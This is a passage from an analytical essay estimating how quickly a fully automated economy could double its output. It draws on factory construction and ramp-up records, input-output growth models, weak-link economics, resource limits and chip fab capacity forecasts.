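The project starts with permits, the purchase of a site and the engineering design. Suppliers then make the large equipment, some of which takes many months, while crews prepare the ground and put up the buildings. Once the equipment is installed, engineers test each system. Operators then grow enough bacteria in small tanks to start the main ones, and start up the plant one part at a time.

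Richards estimated how many months shortening one step alone would save the project. The last two columns add what could shorten each step under automation and why the step would still take some time.

| Step | Assumed cut | Months saved, first plant | Months saved, repeat plant | What could shorten it | What sets a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | All | 0 | 0.7 | Changes in the law | Nothing physical |
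| Site purchase and contracts | Two-thirds | 0.3 | 0.7 | Better planning | Nothing physical |
| Engineering design | A quarter | 0.5 | 0 | Better planning | Physical tests of an untried design |
| Delivery of slow equipment | Half | 0 | 0 | Ordering earlier; robot crews at the suppliers | Time to make and ship the equipment |
| Construction | Two-thirds | 2.7 | 6.9 | Round-the-clock robot crews; prefabrication | Hardening of concrete |
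| Testing | Half | 0 | 1.1 | Robot crews; better planning | Length of a test run |
| Ramp to full output | Faster schedule | 5.5 | 4.5 | Mostly better planning | Growth of the bacteria |
| All of these together | | 20.7 | 19.6 | | |

For the first plant, the savings from making each cut alone add up to only 9 months, but making all the cuts together saves 20.7 months because many steps run in parallel. The project saves no time if only the equipment or only the building is ready early. Evidence that one limit made little difference in the past can therefore understate the effect of automation, which would shorten many steps at once. But a single step that nobody can shorten could cancel most of the gain.

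Even with every cut, the first plant would take 28.8 months and a repeat plant 22.4. Richards says he has no strong justification for the size of the cuts, and he calls the halving of delivery times a placeholder. He was also thinking of human engineers in an emergency, and capable AI designers might reduce design time by far more than a quarter. So 22 months is a plausible target for people building a repeat plant in a great hurry, and robots might well be faster.

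Two simple formulas that predict construction time from a plant's cost give 16 and 24 months for this plant, about half the length of the detailed schedule or less. The formulas describe simpler plants, so build times inferred from cost alone are likely to be too short for the most complex factories.

### Building around the clock

The usual estimate is that working day and night cuts construction time by about two-thirds. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) applied this to emergency food plants. It estimated that such a plant normally takes 87 weeks to build, and that round-the-clock work would cut this to 27 weeks but raise the cost from $329 million to $481 million.

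This figure is calculated, not measured at a plant. Working around the clock provides 4.2 times as many hours as a forty-hour week. If workers get 25 per cent less done per hour, the loss Richards cites for rotating shifts, the same work takes 1/(4.2 × 0.75), or 32 per cent, of the original time. Robots that worked as well at night as by day would take 24 per cent of the original time.

Measurements of shift work suggest that a 25 per cent loss is plausible. Hanna, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of shift work on labor productivity for labor intensive contractor*, found effects ranging from an 11 per cent gain in productivity to a 17 per cent loss, depending on how much shift work a project used. But those projects probably used far less of it than a continuous schedule would, where three-quarters of all hours fall outside the standard week. According to Contractor Magazine's *Schedule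 Compression Can Hurt Productivity on Job*, Hanna found that shift work helps up to about 5 per cent of total hours, and that productivity drops beyond that, especially above 10 per cent. He blamed disturbed sleep and the handover from one crew to the next. Automation could reduce both problems, because robots don't sleep and machines that share one control system would have little to hand over.

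Even if this loss halved productivity, continuous work would finish the job in 48 per cent of the normal time. The bigger weakness is the assumption that more hours can speed up every week of a project. If a fifth of the 87 weeks went on waiting for deliveries, inspections or concrete, the project would take about 40 weeks with round-the-clock crews, not 27. Deliveries alone are a serious constraint on big sites, since a large data centre can need 100 to 200 a day, according to CURT.

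The best measured evidence on how much faster builders work when they have a reason to hurry comes from roads. *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared similar highway contracts in California between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished 30 to 40 per cent faster when the state took speed into account in awarding the contract, and the benefit to commuters was larger than the extra cost. This saving is much smaller than the calculated two-thirds, but it was observed across many projects. Larger savings may have been possible, because contractors only hurried as much as it paid them to. A road is also simpler than a battery plant.

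Fast construction also doesn't shorten the start-up period that follows. García Martínez and colleagues assume that a new plant runs at half capacity for about 22 weeks while operators get it working, however quickly crews built it. The time to full production therefore falls only by about half, from 27 months to 13.

The higher cost of fast building can also slow an industry down. With a fixed budget of $489 billion a year, the world could start about 1,490 of these plants at the normal price but only about 1,020 at the higher one. In the model, fast building produces food sooner, but normal building eventually overtakes it.

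For an economy that reinvests its own output, whether round-the-clock building is worth the extra cost depends on how productive its capital is. Suppose plants normally take two years to build, which makes the effective lag about half that, or one year. Suppose also that building round the clock cuts this lag by 68 per cent, to about four months, and raises the plants' cost by 47 per cent. Under the lag equation, if capital pays for itself in a year at the normal price, its doubling time is about 15 months either way, because the extra cost offsets the time saved. If it pays for itself in three months, round-the-clock building shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five. Robot crews would strengthen the case for building round the clock, since they wouldn't need extra pay for night work.

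### How short could the delays become?

Binder's Part 3 gives the most detailed estimate of the delays that would remain after full automation. He assigns each industry separate delays for building plants, commissioning them (getting them to work after construction), making goods and shipping them. He then shortens these delays for an economy run by advanced AI. He removes all regulatory and administrative time, and reduces construction to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated, assuming robot crews that never stop and extensive prefabrication. He cuts commissioning times, and production cycles outside farming and forestry, to about a third of their original length.

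Some delays have a physical minimum. Concrete gains strength through a chemical reaction with water, and the model allows two weeks for precast parts to cure. Heat-resistant furnace linings also have to cure, and chemical plant operators have to condition their catalysts before normal production. The living cells used to make some drugs take 30 to 60 days to grow. Binder keeps today's times for concrete and cell culture and shortens the growing cycles of crops and trees by only a fifth.

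Most of these minimum times are days or weeks. Without any speed-up, steel takes about three days to produce, cement about a week, and most manufactured goods one to three weeks. A few large products take much longer, such as a ship's hull (about a year) and an airliner (9 to 12 months to assemble). So physics alone doesn't explain why a battery plant takes years to reach full output.

The minimum time also depends on the production method, and producers can sometimes switch to another. Makers of mRNA vaccines, for example, mostly avoided the wait for living cells to grow.

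With the shortened delays, Binder's automated economy doubles about every 12 months, compared with about 10.5 months in his earlier estimate, which ignored delays. The delays add less than two months to each doubling, surprisingly little given how long real factories take to build.

These are modelling assumptions, and some are generous. The fastest plant on record had unusual advantages, and the model applies that plant's speed to every plant at once. Binder also writes that AI did much of the work on the appendices that contain these figures. The assumption about commissioning looks the most optimistic. Binder allows time for commissioning in only 19 of 398 industries, mostly in metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement, chips, aircraft and electric power. Batteries are in none of those groups, so the model probably allows no time for a ramp that can take more than five years today. If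 automation cut a five-year ramp to a third of its length, it would still last 20 months.

### Can AI copy know-how between plants?

Whether ramps would shrink that much depends largely on tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have never written down. For example, an engineer may know from the look of a coated foil that the drying oven is too hot. When a company opens a second plant, it has to send such people there or train new ones, and both take time.

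Automation might remove this delay because an AI system can be copied. If one system ran the first plant for two years, the same system could run the second from its first day, with a record of every sensor reading and every past mistake. With a hundred plants, a fix that worked in one could reach all the others within minutes. Human organisations are bad at sharing knowledge this way. Northvolt failed because it lacked skills that companies in China already had. Those companies had no reason to teach a competitor, a problem that an automated industry under one owner wouldn't have.

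The counterargument is that some of the knowledge a plant needs doesn't exist anywhere yet. Each site has its own machines, humidity and batches of raw material, so settings that work at one site may fail at another, as happened with AstraZeneca's vaccine in Belgium. Even experienced battery makers, who bring their know-how with them, ramp up production more slowly in some regions than in others.

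Faster thinking doesn't remove the time that physical trials take. A plant whose cell cultures grow for 30 to 60 days can complete only 6 to 12 trials a year if each trial depends on the result of the last. A plant with a cycle of one to three weeks can complete 17 to 52. An AI system could run many trials at once, choose them better and learn more from each. It would then need fewer rounds of trials, but each round would still take a full cycle.

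The disagreement is about how much of a ramp is spent relearning what staff at another plant have already learned. Copying an AI system could remove most of the delay if most of the ramp is relearning, but it would help much less if most of it is adjusting to one site or to a design that nobody has used before. The schedule for the bacteria plant gives a rough idea of how much time relearning takes. Experience with an earlier plant saves about seven and a half months out of nearly 50, or 15 per cent, and in the rushed version 6.4 months out of 28.8, or 22 per cent. These are planners' estimates for human teams, who lose much of what they learn between projects, so perfect copying might save more.

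BOE expected its display plant in Chengdu to take at least as long to build as its earlier one in Hefei, perhaps because it had moved to a product that was harder to make. Know-how transfers best when the next plant is the same as the last. An automated industry would lose some of that advantage each time it improved its designs. It could avoid this by freezing them, as the American rubber programme did.

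### What could AI do before the robots arrive?

AI is already helping to design buildings, but the reported gains are weak evidence of how soon factories could open. According to McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry*, early adopters in architecture, engineering and construction report higher productivity in design, modelling and checking whether a plan is practical to build, but these are companies' own claims about office work. McKinsey also projects that AI and other automation will create about $228 billion a year in value for the American industry by 2030, but that figure doesn't measure time saved. Faster drawings may not bring the opening date forward much. In the schedule for the bacteria plant, cutting engineering time by a quarter saved two weeks on the first plant and nothing on a repeat.

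Davidson and Hadshar expect much larger gains from AI-directed human labour, the first of their three stages. Their tenfold estimate rests on these factors:

| Factor | Assumed gain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
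| More manual workers | 2x | A judgement about how many office workers would switch |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. There is some evidence for the first factor, but the gap between the best worker and the average one doesn't show what everyone could do with good instructions. Pay is a poor measure of output because it also depends on where people live and how many employers want to hire them.

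The second factor has the weakest support. Top firms may be more productive because they hire better workers, which would count the first factor twice, or because they own better machines, which advice can't supply. For manufacturing, Binder reports that a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant in its industry. Only about a third of the spread between plants reflects things that AI could plausibly improve, such as management and workers' education. That implies a gain of 10 to 15 per cent, not 200. Unlike the higher estimate, Binder's counts machines and materials among the inputs, which makes it the better measure here because a new factory needs them as well as labour. With Binder's figure for the second factor, the three factors multiply to about 4.5.

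The third factor is plausible as a count of workers, but doubling the workforce doubles output only if the new workers have machines and materials to work with. For a while, they could run existing machines through the night, but the plants would also need twice the steel, chemicals and parts.

AI-directed labour could still greatly ease some of the limits that past builders faced. A system that guided newcomers through each step might have let Lonza hire from a much larger pool within weeks, though it would not have shortened the wait for filters.

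## Can a whole economy multiply as fast as one industry?

The battery, vaccine and wartime industries all drew their supplies from a much larger economy. If all industries tried to double at once, they would compete for the same steel, power, machines and labour.

Suppose an industry needs one dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly output and grows by 60 per cent a year, about as fast as battery capacity grew from 2020 to 2023. Each year it needs new capital worth 60 per cent of its output. If the industry makes up 0.2 per cent of the economy, that investment equals 0.12 per cent of the economy's output, too little to affect other industries much. The battery boom was about this size in 2023, when companies invested $110 billion in battery factories and the world economy produced a little over $100 trillion.

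After ten years at that pace, the industry's output would equal 22 per cent of today's national output, and it would need new capital worth 13 per cent. Binder puts all American investment in buildings, equipment and housing at about 13 per cent of GDP. The industry would therefore use all of that investment, leaving none for building houses or replacing worn-out lorries elsewhere. If investment stayed at that level, the industry's growth would fall to 30 per cent a year by the time it had doubled again. Battery makers would reach the limit sooner, at about 14 per cent of the economy, because their plants cost about one and a half times their annual sales.

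Outside money, like outside steel, can speed up one industry's growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in less than six months. It treats the resulting growth rate as a soft lower bound, because eager investors would add money and robots could then multiply faster than their own earnings allow. That is right while robots are a small part of the economy, but once most of the economy is making robots and their parts, little outside money is left to add.

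Whether automation can finance itself is a separate question from whether machines can build machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI systems can finance further automation without any savings from wages. Before then, fast automation can undermine itself, because workers who lose their wages stop saving. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers total output, if it shifts enough income to the owners of machines. Their model is purely theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how soon breakaway would come.

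### Input-output analysis

To work out how fast all industries could grow together, we need to know what each one uses. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. The American government surveys businesses every five years to make these tables, and publishes others that list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

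Imagine an automated economy with only two industries. One makes equipment, which here includes machines, robots and buildings. The other makes materials, which here include steel, cement and electricity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Making $100 of equipment a year uses up $50 of materials and requires $50 of equipment in place.
2. Making those $50 of materials requires another $75 of equipment, because furnaces and power stations are expensive relative to what they produce.
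3. The economy therefore needs $125 of equipment to make $100 of new equipment a year.
4. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, $12.50 of the new equipment replaces it. The other $87.50 adds 70 per cent to the stock.

A continuous growth rate of 0.7 a year means that the stock doubles about every 12 months. In symbols, let e be the equipment needed per dollar of yearly equipment output, m the equipment needed per dollar of yearly materials output, a the materials used per dollar of equipment, and d the share of the stock that wears out each year. Then

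g = 1/(e + a·m) − d = 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) − 0.1 = 0.7

The same example shows how one industry can grow faster than the whole economy. Suppose the equipment industry is small, and outside investors pay for its materials. It needs only its own $50 of equipment to make $100 a year. After replacing $5 of worn-out equipment, it has $95 a year to add to a stock of $50, so it doubles in four to five months. It can grow almost three times as fast as the two industries together because others have already built the furnaces and power stations.

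The 12-month figure also depends on 40 per cent of the equipment being in the equipment industry and 60 per cent in materials. An economy that starts with a different split has to rebalance first.

With hundreds of industries, the method is the same but needs a computer. Let x be a list of every industry's output. Let A record the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment and buildings that have to be in place. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

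x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what wears out and what the economy adds to its capital. Only one growth rate, g, allows every industry to have positive output, and it is the maximum. The corresponding x is the mix of industries that allows the economy to grow at that rate.

### Binder's growth rates

Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, adding robots and data centres to replace the workers. The table gives his main results.

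| Case | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, all output reinvested | 9–14 months |
| Today's methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Today's methods, saving set by a standard economic model | 15–26 months |
| Today's methods, no fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Reoptimised methods, all output reinvested | 4–8 months |

The range of 9 to 14 months depends on how hard plants run. For the 14-month figure, Binder uses roughly the output that manufacturers say they could sustain in a national emergency. For the 9-month figure, he assumes that every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. In both cases, he allows six months for buildings to enter service and one month for equipment, and assumes that mines need twice as much capital as they do now.

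The cost of robots and computing affects growth more than Binder suggests in his summary for general readers, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect it. In his detailed results, if plants keep their current working hours, making robots ten times as expensive and the computing requirement ten times as large lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. That is still very fast compared with any economy in history.

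The range of 4 to 8 months assumes that producers change their methods, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. Part of the gain comes from dropping offices and other things that only humans need, and from using cheaper, shorter-lived machines. Part also comes from going back to older methods. Since 1947, American companies have replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed for each dollar of output. Binder finds that if labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could multiply more than twice as fast as today's. With cheap robots, a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers might be a better plant to copy than a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more machinery.

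Binder identified 97 kinds of goods he could compare across time and had a computer choose the best method for each from five different years. Together with the other changes, this cuts the doubling time to between four and a half and five months. The comparison is shaky for many of these goods because it relies on inflation-adjusted dollar values, and most machines, unlike steel beams, are no longer much the same product as in 1947. If Binder compares only goods he can measure in physical units, and removes only what human workers need, the doubling time is about seven and a half months. This estimate is safer, but it still relies on his optimistic assumptions about how far automation could shorten delays.

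### The first doublings

An economy could not reach these rates as soon as it was fully automated, because it would have the wrong mix of industries. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Binder modelled the shift to a new mix as a planning problem with 71 industries, in which a planner invests to maximize long-run growth while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

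In this model, machinery and metals production doubles within months, because current production is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity generation takes much longer to double, because the country already produces a lot of electricity and power plants need a great deal of capital. Binder estimates that generation would double in about four years and double again in another two.

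Without construction lags, electricity would take just under six years to double if people consumed 80 per cent of output and reinvested the rest, and about two and a half years if they consumed very little. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent makes almost no difference, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb the extra money any faster.

Conversion also helps much less than it did with vaccines. When Binder lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts, electricity doubles at most a few months sooner, even if almost nothing is wasted. Most existing capital either makes things people need or is housing, which is of little use for building factories. A vaccine company can take over another company's filling line because there are many such lines and only one urgent product, but if every industry is expanding, few have plants to give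 up.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers. American war industries had a similar problem in 1943, when many were expanding at once and shortages of workers, materials and plants slowed them all. The early years of an industrial explosion might therefore resemble the later part of a war economy more than the battery boom, in which one industry faced little competition for suppliers.

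### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two simpler ways, and both give about a year. The first compares factories' annual output with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so at that rate it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They argue that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, bringing the doubling time to a year or less.

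The paper gives both dollar figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, since Binder counts about $27 trillion of privately owned equipment and buildings in the United States. The error doesn't affect the estimate, because the ratio is the same either way. Anyone reusing the figures should still check them against the official data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

The second estimate starts with a robot that does the same job as a person earning $40,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are needed, and building them quickly is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's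 cost today.

A table in the same appendix inverts the formulas for both estimates, dividing a factory's yearly output by the value of its capital and a worker's wage by the cost of a robot. With those formulas, a more productive machine would take longer to copy itself. The calculations in the text use the correct ratios.

The first method is the better of the two, and Davidson and Hadshar also give it more weight. Its weakest part is the factor of two to four for AI management. Binder's evidence on the differences between plants supports a gain of only 10 to 15 per cent, which would leave the doubling time at nearly two years. The method also leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories, and power plants need much more capital per dollar of output. Davidson and Hadshar conclude at the end of the appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", a more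 cautious estimate than "about a year".

### Tasks that machines can't do

All these estimates assume full automation. Many economists doubt that it will come soon and expect the tasks left for people to hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". If a factory needs both machining and inspection, unlimited machined parts are no use without someone to inspect them.

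How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, production needs every task in fixed proportion. As σ approaches 1, no task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by

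(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use σ = 1/2 as their main case, which simplifies the formula to 1/(1 − s). They estimate that cognitive work now done by people makes up a third of the economy, so output would rise by only half even if AI became infinitely good at all of it.

When Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, and output becomes infinite around 2060. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

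Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than one might think, because everyone who lost a job elsewhere could do them. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before workers ran short. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

With 95 per cent of the economy automated and σ = 1/2, the formula gives the same limit, a 20-fold rise in output. But Binder moves all the workers to the remaining tasks and keeps the proportions fixed, while in the formula, workers stay where they are and companies make do with less of what those workers produce. If both happened, the limit would be higher. On the other hand, a displaced accountant can't immediately rewire a power station, so output might stall well before it had grown 20-fold.

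Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task at once, but Coey argues that real companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Accounting for either point would make growth faster, though Coey has not built a model to show by how much.

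Other people expect much faster growth than either of Jones and Tonetti's main simulations produces. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a scenario of Jones's in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, and predicts at least 30 per cent by then because automation will come sooner. That is one blogger's forecast, but it shows that the two sides disagree mainly about when machines will take over the remaining tasks. They agree much more about what would happen afterwards, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth when they assume that machines eventually do everything. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect a late start or a slow approach to full automation, but they give little reason to expect slow growth after it.

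### Mines and energy

Minerals would probably slow growth only slightly. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals, because miners have already dug up much of the best ore. The average ore they now dig contains about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with 2 per cent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times the size of today's would need twice as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper, and one ten times the size would need more than three times as much. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on the economy as a whole. In Binder's model, poorer metal ores add about a week to each doubling. Companies could also replace copper with aluminium, which is abundant, in most wiring.

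The speed of mining is a bigger problem than the quantity in the ground. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. To double everything made of copper in one year, mines would have to produce another 800 million tonnes, about 35 times the 23 million tonnes they now produce annually. This exaggerates the need, since an economy built for growth would copy its factories and not its houses. Still, the speed of mining helps explain why the first doublings would be slower than the later ones.

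Oil is the one major resource that would run short. Binder estimates that the world has already used about half of its recoverable oil and 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, so the economy would have to switch to other fuels after one or two doublings. Natural gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

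The alternative is to run industry on electricity from solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear plants. These need more capital than fossil-fuel plants, so Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one at today's costs. Even that could be too fast. One reader pointed out that a reliable solar grid needs much more than four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. The battery record bears directly on the whole economy here, because growth on solar power would depend on battery factories multiplying at least as fast as everything else.

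### Old data and fixed proportions

Binder's tables record the inputs American companies used in 2017, and his basic model assumes that their proportions never change. In one respect this makes it stricter than Jones and Tonetti's model, because it treats every material and machine as a weak link. A real economy could replace scarce copper with aluminium, but the basic model doesn't allow this. On balance, fixed proportions probably lead the model to underestimate how fast the economy would grow.

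There is some evidence that such proportions stay steady for a few years. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed much less between 1945 and 1950 than today's economy would have to change to become self-copying.

The tables could also hide shortages, because they divide the economy into about 400 industries and a scarce component disappears into the average for its industry. The shortages that delayed vaccine makers in 2021 were of filters and plastic bags, and no table would have predicted them. A shortage of advanced chips could be much more serious. Changing the number of industries is a partial test for this problem. If averaging hid many bottlenecks, growth should look slower in a more detailed table, but it looks slightly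 faster, with a doubling time of 10.5 months for 398 industries and about 12 months for 71. So averaging doesn't seem to inflate the growth rate at that level of detail, though the tables would still miss a shortage of a single component.

### Would anyone allow it?

Governments could slow growth by banning robots, refusing permits for power plants, or taxing output heavily to pay for things people want now. Binder accepts that regulations would slow growth but doubts they could stop it. If one American state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and a country that banned them would see its rivals grow richer and stronger. He also thinks people would keep wanting more goods for a long time. Giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

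This is a good argument that some country would eventually allow rapid growth. It is a weaker argument that growth would be close to the maximum anywhere, because a government can welcome robots and still refuse a new power station every few miles. A country also faces less competitive pressure if its rivals refuse too.

Binder's calculations show what a fully automated economy could do if its owners reinvested most of the output and governments let them. A forecast would also have to account for the chance of full automation and the chance that owners and governments would then make those choices. Input-output tables contain no information about either.

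### Is the agreement a coincidence?

The whole-economy estimates are close to the records for single industries. Binder's 9 to 14 months and Davidson and Hadshar's one year fall between American wartime tanks, which doubled every five to six months, and vehicle batteries, which doubled every 16 to 17 months in their best three years. This does not necessarily mean that two independent methods give the same answer.

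The growth rates of battery factories and Binder's economy are probably similar for different reasons. Higher electric car sales would probably have made battery factories multiply faster, but they would not have changed Binder's result. Battery makers also needed outside money to grow fast, because most of their sales revenue went to suppliers and workers. Binder's economy grows fast because everyone in it, including suppliers, reinvests everything they earn, and there are no workers to pay.

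The ranges are also wide enough that some overlap was likely. Binder's cases run from 4 to 26 months. The industrial records run from 2 months for early penicillin to 8 years for robotic arms, so choosing the right industry can produce agreement. The two whole-economy estimates also aren't independent of each other. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting their first method, and both estimates use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

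The records are more useful for checking the models' inputs. Input-output tables show whether suppliers could keep up with one another, which no single industry's record can. The records show how long real plants take to open and reach full output, which Binder has to assume. The lag equation, g = k·e^(−gτ), combines the two. Binder's economy grows at about 0.79 a year before he allows for delays, so k = 0.79. If all new capital took two years to build, the effective lag, τ, would be about one year and the economy would double every 17 months. If it also took five years to ramp up, as many battery plants do, the effective lag would be three and a half years and the doubling time 29 months.

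Those figures are too slow for much of the economy, because a lorry or a machine tool doesn't need a two-year build or a five-year ramp. But they show how much the doubling time depends on such delays. With the build and ramp times of today's battery plants, a fully automated economy would take nearly two and a half years to double. It would double in one year only if automation removed most of that wait.

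## Do these records carry over to leading-edge chip fabs?

Robots and the AI systems that replace office workers all need processors, so an automated economy can't keep growing faster than its supply of computing power. The best processors come from leading-edge fabs, which use the most advanced process in volume production. World capacity for advanced chips is doubling about every five years, whereas battery capacity recently doubled in about two years. Chip capacity is growing more slowly partly because chips are hard to make and partly because chipmakers are cautious about building fabs.

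### Four kinds of factory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, is spending $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan. That is about $22 billion each. The table compares such a fab with the other plants. The vaccine figures date from 2020 and 2021, and the entries for process steps, feature sizes and the display ramp are order-of-magnitude estimates.

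| | Leading-edge fab | Battery plant | Display plant | mRNA vaccine plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | about $22 billion | about $7 billion for 50 GWh a year | about $9 billion (BOE's plan for Chengdu) | about $80 million per line, for 100 million doses a year |
| Build time | 2–3 years | up to about 2 years | 2–3 years | 5–8 months at an existing site, about 2 years for a new one |
| Ramp time | 1–2 years | often more than 5 years | about 1 year | a few months |
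| Process steps | 1,000 or more | about 20 | 100–200 | about 10 |
| Smallest feature | 10–15 nanometres | coatings tens of micrometres thick | about 2 micrometres | no printed pattern |
| Suppliers of the critical machine | 1 (lithography) | many (coating) | 2 main ones (lithography) | several (tanks and mixers) |

The number of steps matters because faults accumulate. Suppose each step ruins one chip in 1,000, independently of the others. After 20 steps, 98 per cent of the chips still work, but after 1,000 steps only 37 per cent do. To reach a yield of 90 per cent over 1,000 steps, a fab must ruin no more than about one chip in 10,000 at each step.

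Even so, TSMC's stated ramp time is shorter than that of most battery plants. TSMC's long experience probably explains some of the difference, and battery makers often fill their sites in stages or lack orders. So a complicated process doesn't always mean a slow ramp, at least for the company that knows it best.

### How long does a fab take to build?

According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp up. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to build fabs, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but other evidence supports his estimate.

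TrendForce cites a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, the fabs took 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from groundbreaking to production. Japan was fastest, at 584 days. Taiwan averaged 654 days and the United States 736, only about 12 per cent longer than Taiwan.

More recent figures show a much wider gap. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the average in Taiwan at 19 months from permitting and design to handover. Exyte builds fabs, so it has good data. Semiconductor Digest reports the company's figures as 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design to the first wafers. Handover may come before the first wafers, which would exaggerate the gap. Exyte's figures also include time before groundbreaking, which CSET's leave out, and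 CSET's average includes many older and simpler fabs.

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock. Robot crews could remove the second cause, but they would make less difference in Taiwan, where builders apparently already work day and night. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also blames regulation and calls for help with it at every level of American government.

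Much work remains after a fab's building is finished. A large fab holds about 2,000 process tools, each with around 50 connections to pipes, power and other services. Wei said in April on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction of the second Arizona fab was complete but that volume production would start only in the second half of 2027. That leaves at least 14 months to install machines and get the process working.

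Most of the money also goes on machines. Exyte says that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, that machines cost about the same, and that a whole fab costs roughly 20 per cent more in the West. If all three figures are right, construction makes up about a fifth of the cost of an Asian fab and machines make up the rest. A country that learned to put up the building in six months would still have to buy the machines.

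### Growth in advanced capacity

SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, forecast in June 2025 that advanced chipmaking capacity would grow by about 14 per cent a year from 2024 to 2028, which means doubling every 64 months. It counts any process labelled 7 nanometres or below as advanced. (These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) The forecast growth is fastest from 2024 to 2026, when capacity rises by 36 per cent, a doubling time of about 54 months.

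| Year | World capacity at 7 nm and below (wafers a month) | Standard EUV machines sold or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 | 42 |
| 2025 | 982,000 | 44 |
| 2026 | 1.16 million | about 65 |
| 2027 | | about 85 |
| 2028 | 1.4 million | about 110, under study |

The forecast may now be too low. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected companies to spend $133 billion that year on equipment for fabs using 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips. By the third quarter, SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) had raised this to $149 billion, 31 per cent more than in 2025. It still forecast that total 300-millimetre capacity would grow by only about 8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. A 31 per cent rise in spending increases the capacity that companies add each year, but that addition is small compared with what already exists.

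Chipmakers also spend some of the money on making better chips instead of more wafers. EMSNow reports that memory makers planned to spend 29 per cent more on equipment in 2026, yet SEMI expected their capacity to rise only from 4.1 to 4.2 million wafers a month the following year. Wafer counts therefore understate growth in computing power. For example, TSMC's next process, due in 2028, will fit almost 20 per cent more circuitry onto the same area than its newest one.

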